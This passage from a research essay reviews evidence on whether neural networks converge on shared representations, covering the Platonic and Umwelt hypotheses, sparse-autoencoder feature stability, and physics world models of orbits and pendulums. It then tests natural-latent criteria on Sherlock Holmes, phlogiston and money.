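It is less clear whether networks also agree about larger-scale structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tested a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure joins all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that two networks share. The overlap also tended to increase with the networks' capability, even after the correction for chance, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

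Shi and colleagues reply that these links largely repeat the local measure. Any such set links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links.

Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence that global agreement disappears. The correction takes its threshold from the best match among all pairs of layers in the shuffled data. In practice, this threshold follows the layers whose activity varies in the most directions, and it can rise faster with model size than the real score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, it changed the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested, so they regard global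 convergence as an open question. Some of these trends rest on only three model sizes.

The way the activity was prepared, a seemingly minor choice, mattered just as much. For the BLOOMZ family, Shi and colleagues found that similarity correlated with model size at 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for shared neighbours when they prepared the activity as Huh and colleagues had, which includes limiting extreme values. When they only rescaled each vector to the same length, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends on the items in the test as well as on the networks. A flawed measure therefore remains a serious rival explanation for trends with size, although some agreement above chance is not in doubt.

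### Agreement that comes from training

Two networks can also agree because of how people train them. Shi and colleagues show this with a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. If we stretch the compressed version along some direction and have the second matrix undo the stretch, the output doesn't change, so no amount of data can determine the distances between items in the compressed version.

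They trained 48 pairs of these networks at each of several sample sizes. Without further restriction, no pair passed the tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. When they added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, networks trained on at least 4,096 examples agreed reliably. The penalty was the common cause of their agreement about distances.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives a related result for another solvable model. Independently trained networks of this type can learn perfectly matching representations, even though most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't match one another. Success at the task therefore can't explain the match without an account of how training selects among equally good solutions.

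Changing the training objective can show which parts of the agreement between models depend on it. In another simplified model, Shi and colleagues compared two versions of the training that Huh and colleagues had analysed, in which a network learns to tell related pairs from random ones. With enough data, both versions ranked the distances between items in the same order, but the distances differed. Agreement about the order can't be due to a shared objective in this case, so it is better evidence about the data than agreement about distances would be. Results on larger trained networks contradicted several predictions from these simple models.

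### Whether individual features recur

Two networks could represent the same items as neighbours without containing the same concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers compare individual features, but the method first has to give consistent results on a single network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize them. Each SAE feature has one direction for detecting it and another for reconstructing the model's activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if both of its directions had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1).

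| Network | Features in each SAE | Share that recurred with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | about 131,000 | 30% |

Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia network with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other SAE. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", did recur almost exactly. An older SAE design was more consistent, and earlier work with smaller SAEs of that type had found more than 90% of features in common on GPT-2.

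Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the 96 SAEs had only about 16,000 features each, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions the SAEs use to reconstruct the layer's activity.

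Removing the stable features damaged the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

Taken together, however, the unstable features from one SAE covered nearly the same part of the network's activity as those from another, so they were not just noise. The SAEs used different axes to describe that part, much as Bob can replace size and brightness with two blends of them. A low share of matching features can therefore exaggerate how much two SAEs differ in the information they capture from a network.

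Matching features by direction may also overstate agreement, because features with similar directions can affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effects on the output. In the vision network DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

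All these figures compare SAEs on one network. Even a 100% match would show only that the method is reliable, not that another network has the same concepts. Huh and colleagues review some evidence from comparisons between networks. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. The combined network still worked well, even though one of the originals had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Amil Dravid and others later found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks. These results make it unlikely that every feature is peculiar to one network, but they don't measure what share of a language model's concepts would recur in a model trained on unrelated text.

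### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, April 2026) proposes another explanation for agreement. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on petals that people can't see, but it doesn't see red. The paper extends this idea to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, data and objectives. On this view, networks agree where these constraints overlap and need not be approaching a single best representation.

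The networks in studies of agreement have very similar Umwelts, or perceived worlds. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures, often with human vision in mind. Even a wide range of models may therefore represent only a small part of the range of possible learners.

Their proposed experiment would sample networks much more widely to find where agreement stops. Researchers would train networks on data such as smells or echoes, with less familiar architectures and with objectives other than recognising objects. They would then measure which networks resemble one another. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, capable networks should form one cluster, and networks outside it should differ from it unsystematically. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts several clusters, each with its own constraints and good solutions.

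Existing evidence gives the Umwelt hypothesis some support. Most standard vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape, and this difference is systematic. Bosch and colleagues also cite many differences between species, but these are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis because Huh and colleagues accept that learners can't converge if they receive fundamentally different information. The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute with a single universal concept because it allows for constraints that all learners share. The two sides disagree mainly about how common such concepts are.

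*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues for convergence using evidence from fourteen studies in areas including vision, language and neuroscience. But it limits this claim to networks that learn from "semantically related data", and it presents convergence as an observed regularity, not a theorem. The proposed experiment would test what happens when the data are not related in this way.

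Agreement is stronger evidence when the learners have very different inputs. In an example from Bosch and colleagues, echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but each can reveal a solid obstacle. If learners with such different inputs all have a concept of obstacles, a good explanation is that obstacles exist. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that a concept is spurious. For example, the ultraviolet patterns on petals are real even though humans can't see them.

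### Quirks, shared data and the world

Finding the same concept in several further training runs is strong evidence that it isn't an accident of one run. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs. The chance of finding an unstable feature in all of three further runs would be at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

An artefact of the shared training data would probably reappear in every network trained on that data, as would a feature of the world. If both are certain to reappear, training more networks on that data does not change the odds between the two explanations.

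Suppose an artefact has a 10% chance of recurring in data from an unrelated source, while a feature of the world has an 80% chance. Finding a concept again then multiplies the odds that it corresponds to a feature of the world by eight. But few sources are truly unrelated. Almost any large collection of English text mentions Sherlock Holmes, and a large collection of photographs is likely to include actors in deerstalker hats. A language model and a vision network could therefore agree about Holmes even though he never existed.

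## Trials on theoretical quantities, fictions and abandoned concepts

A criterion is easier to judge when it is tested on concepts whose status is already known. Physicists still rely on force and energy, Sherlock Holmes never existed, and chemists gave up phlogiston more than two centuries ago. Researchers have looked for physical quantities inside networks trained on simulated motion, and have tested how language models handle fictional statements. We have to apply the definitions to Holmes, phlogiston and money ourselves.

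### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also finds the force. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999.

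Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks from a few examples. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on the current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 data sets, each with 100 examples labelled by a random linear function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had relied on the Newtonian state, the copies would have produced similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often produced different outputs for nearly identical states and similar outputs for very different ones.

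Vafa and colleagues also tested the model on gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². They trained it further to predict the size of this force, then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three didn't contain the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method given the true state.

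The formulas show that the force predictions were poor, but not that the network contained five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of predictions. The nearest-neighbour method had an advantage because it received the masses. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so the positions determine its acceleration but not the force on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network did no better.

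The network may have kept only what it needed to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the board game Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the real board.

### Two descriptions of one orbit

A test for natural latents would not favour Newton's description of an ideal orbit over Kepler's. This follows from applying the definitions, although none of the orbit studies makes the argument. Let the observables be a planet's positions before a given moment and its positions after it. Newton would describe the planet at that moment by its position, its velocity and the strength of the sun's pull. Kepler would give the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the planet's place on it, its direction of travel and its period.

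We can calculate either description from the other. The positions on each side of the moment determine both descriptions, and once we know either description, the positions on one side give no further information about those on the other. Apart from rounding, both descriptions are therefore natural latents, and they are the same latent under different labels. The test can establish that a model of the orbit needs this information, but not that it should use the concept of force.

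Training does favour one form over the other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, a linear read-out of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly can't precisely calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

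Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the exact coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The orbits they used were simpler because every sun had the same mass. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for each description.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
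|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

It makes sense that the network with two positions represented the force. The next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so acceleration, which is equivalent to force in these data, is the only quantity the network has to work out. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. That network also predicted better, because the ellipse was less sensitive to noise. Selecting the best predictor would therefore have favoured Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

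### Whether the test destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the original experiment. They objected that further training changes the network being measured. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network and fitted a single linear probe for all time steps. The probe recovered the inverse-square law on orbits outside the training range, with correlations above 0.90. Further training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. It made the network discard speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass.

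Further training can also make a network pass a test that the original network should fail. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. Linear probes on the unchanged networks recovered the energy poorly, as they should have. When the researchers trained a whole network further, the average error in its energy predictions was only 18%.

The two studies of orbits can both be right, because Internò and colleagues tested whether the network already contained information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it would use the Newtonian state when it learned a new task from limited data.

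### Energy that a network contains but does not use

Energy is a better test case than force because it should clearly count as grounded. Suppose someone measures a frictionless pendulum's angle and speed at two moments separated by a long, random interval. If we know the pendulum's mass and length, we can calculate its energy from the measurement at either moment. Once we know the energy, one measurement gives no further information about the other, because the pendulum could be at any point of its swing. By the definitions, energy is a natural latent between the two measurements.

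Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the network's value along the probe's direction with the value from a different swing. If the network had been using that value, its prediction should have changed in step with the difference in energy, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. The network did not need the energy, because the current angle and speed are enough to predict the next state.

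They also trained a new output on the same activity to predict the highest angle the pendulum would reach. Overwriting the energy now changed this prediction as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. This is unsurprising, because the highest angle depends only on the energy. The negative result is also limited, because a network may store the same quantity along several directions, and overwriting one leaves the others intact.

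A similar result held for Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters trained on fluid simulations. But a network trained to predict the next state in a simulation of waves barely encoded the energy in linear form (R² = 0.13). Like the lamp in the network whose output covered only the moth, energy in these networks is grounded in the data but unused or hard to find.

### Whether AI scientists agree on a theory

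Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that make the same predictions using different central quantities. If T is an object's kinetic energy and V is its potential energy, the Hamiltonian is T + V and the Lagrangian is T − V. For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, T = ½y² and V = ½x², where x is position and y is speed. Both formulations give an acceleration of −x. In the Hamiltonian formulation, this is minus the rate at which T + V changes with x, and in the Lagrangian formulation, it is the rate at which T − V changes with x.

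Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built networks that could learn a Lagrangian, a Hamiltonian or something else. Each network learned one function of position and speed for each physical system. A shared layer then predicted acceleration by combining 172 terms, most of them built from the function's derivatives. The networks had the same design but different random starting points. Fu and colleagues classified a network as Hamiltonian if kinetic energy (T) and potential energy (V) entered its function with the same sign, and as Lagrangian if their signs were opposite.

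When trained only on springs or simple pendulums, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian form fitted the networks' internal terms with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. Fu and colleagues concluded that two AI scientists agree, with some caveats.

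The Hamiltonian rule requires momentum, but the networks were given speed. For the more complex systems, the two aren't proportional, so the Hamiltonian rule could not fit the data well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the shift to the Lagrangian less surprising. But it may not fully explain the shift, which began with gravity, where momentum is still proportional to speed.

The evidence of agreement may also simply reflect the networks' accuracy. Fu and colleagues found strong correlations between the main patterns of activity in 50 networks. For the simpler systems, however, that pattern mostly matched the true acceleration, which the networks had to predict. Any two accurate networks would share this pattern, even if they computed the acceleration using different theories.

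### Sherlock Holmes

Holmes is a harder case for the criteria because all the texts about him agree on the main points. A reader who knows only that Holmes lives in one of eight equally likely London streets would have 3 bits of uncertainty about which one. The following table applies the redundancy condition to his street and to the street where Conan Doyle lived in a given year. The entries are idealised, not measured.

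| Observables | Error for Holmes's street | Error for Conan Doyle's street |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of a large collection of text | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The collection and that year's census records | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The collection and London's tourist signs | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Either half of the collection is enough to identify Holmes's street, as is either of two extracts from the stories. The street isn't a complete natural latent, because the halves also share the names of his friends, the plots and the English language. But the street is redundant, and by that standard Holmes's address is as well grounded in text as Conan Doyle's.

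The two halves agree because Conan Doyle chose a street and other people repeated the choice. That choice was a real event, so the test has correctly found a common cause. However, the test can't determine whether to describe that cause as a detective's address or an author's decision.

Census records separate the two cases because they depend on who lived in a house, not on what novelists wrote. Tourist signs also exist outside the text, but they don't separate the cases because the people who put them up had read the stories. Adding observables from outside the text therefore helps only if they aren't derived from it, and someone has to know enough about their origins to check.

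A large text collection includes encyclopedias that describe Holmes as fictional, so both halves also establish that fact. A model trained on the collection could learn to treat Holmes differently from Conan Doyle, but only because the people who wrote the text already knew which of them was real.

### Fictional and invented statements in language models

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how 21 language models handle such differences. The researchers used true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They added fictional statements, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and statements with invented names, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

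They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then retrained it with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and measured what share of the true statements it had previously classified as true it now rejected. This share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues showed models 100 fictional or invented statements before asking whether a true statement was correct. The table shows the median rate, across models, at which a model stopped calling a statement true.

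| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Bikini Bottom appears in many texts, so facts about it are redundant over text, as Holmes's address is. Norminsk should appear in none. The difference in the table therefore fits a distinction between names that have a stable meaning in text and names that don't, rather than one between real and fictional places. Having a stable meaning in text is close to what Dies and colleagues call familiarity.

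The probe results don't show that the models represent fictional statements as fictional either. Relabelling those statements as true would leave the true ones largely unaffected whether the model stored the two close together or far apart. The models' answers are also hard to interpret as changes of belief, because a hundred strange statements may make a model more likely to answer "neither true nor false" without changing its beliefs.

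### Phlogiston and the weight of burnt metal

According to phlogiston theory, a metal lost phlogiston when heat turned it into a powder called a calx, now known as an oxide. Charcoal could turn a calx back into metal, supposedly by returning the phlogiston. We can apply the natural latent conditions to a simplified version of this evidence with four equally likely samples.

| Sample | Burns or forms a calx | Turns copper calx into copper | Weight of the solid after heating in air |
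|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | yes | yes | falls to almost nothing |
| Iron filings | yes | yes | rises by up to 43% |
| Iron calx | no | no | unchanged |
| Sand | no | no | unchanged |

If the observables are whether a sample burns and how it affects copper calx, "contains phlogiston" is an exact natural latent, because either observable determines it and neither varies once it is known. But "can take up oxygen" has the same value as "contains phlogiston" for every sample, so the phlogiston and oxygen theories have different names for the same latent. On this evidence, the test is right to pass the concept, but it can't distinguish between the names.

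If phlogiston had ordinary weight, both charcoal and iron should get lighter when it leaves, but the weighings show that iron gets heavier. A model that predicts a loss for iron is therefore no longer adequate, so the translation theorem doesn't apply to it. The weight lost also fails the redundancy condition, because knowing that a sample burns doesn't tell us whether it is charcoal, which gets lighter, or iron, which gets heavier. Across the four samples, this leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty.

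The yes-or-no latent for whether a sample contains phlogiston passes the test, because weight changes in exactly the samples that supposedly contain it. This supports the structural realists' view that the theory was partly right, although its chemists were wrong about which substance moved and in which direction.

Burning 12 grams of carbon produces 44 grams of gas, so if we collect the gas, charcoal and iron both gain weight overall. A defender of phlogiston could explain this by giving it negative weight, as some chemists proposed. The amount of phlogiston lost would then always correspond to the amount of oxygen gained. Under natural latents, this is another change of labels, so we need a different reason to reject negative weight, such as its poor fit with the rest of physics.

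### Wentworth on unnatural concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for some human concepts that don't match natural ones. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan's interview for AXRP, Wentworth suggests that one can recognise such a concept when people use the same word but keep getting confused talking to each other, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He adds that social pressure can make some words bad abstractions, particularly in politics.

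Filan asked about whales, which people once classified as fish. Wentworth doesn't consider this classification unnatural. Words refer to clusters of similar things, and whales are near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. The fish cluster is more useful for predicting the shape of a whale's body, and the mammal cluster for predicting its metabolism and genes. Once biologists could read genetic code, classifying animals by descent became more useful for most purposes.

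Confusion is an imperfect sign that a concept refers to nothing. Phlogiston chemists understood one another well enough to run laboratories, and readers of Conan Doyle rarely disagree about who Holmes is. Easy communication therefore shows that people share a concept, but not that it refers to anything. Confusion can also arise when people use one word for two concepts that both refer to something, as happened with heat and temperature before the eighteenth century.

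Money is a useful test because people created it, though Wentworth doesn't mention it in his discussion of unnatural concepts. Suppose a central bank withdraws a design of banknote, and we don't know whether today is before or after the withdrawal. The two are equally likely, so we have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a note of that design is money. Analysing the paper in a laboratory doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the withdrawal didn't change the note physically. Watching either of two well-informed shopkeepers respond to the note removes the uncertainty. The note's status as money is therefore redundant over people's behaviour but not over the note's physical properties.

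Money also does fairly well by Wentworth's own sign, since people seldom misunderstand each other about whether a shop will take a banknote. Savings accounts, like whales, are near the edge of a cluster, and people do disagree about whether they count as money. This is partly why economists publish several measures of the money supply.

Under these definitions, money is more like Holmes than like temperature, because the redundancy of both money and Holmes comes from what people say and do. Either of two shopkeepers can reveal whether a note is money, just as either a story or a tourist sign can reveal where Holmes lives. But people make a note money by accepting it, and nothing they say or do can make Holmes a real detective. The probabilities don't capture this difference, so anyone applying the test has to know it already.
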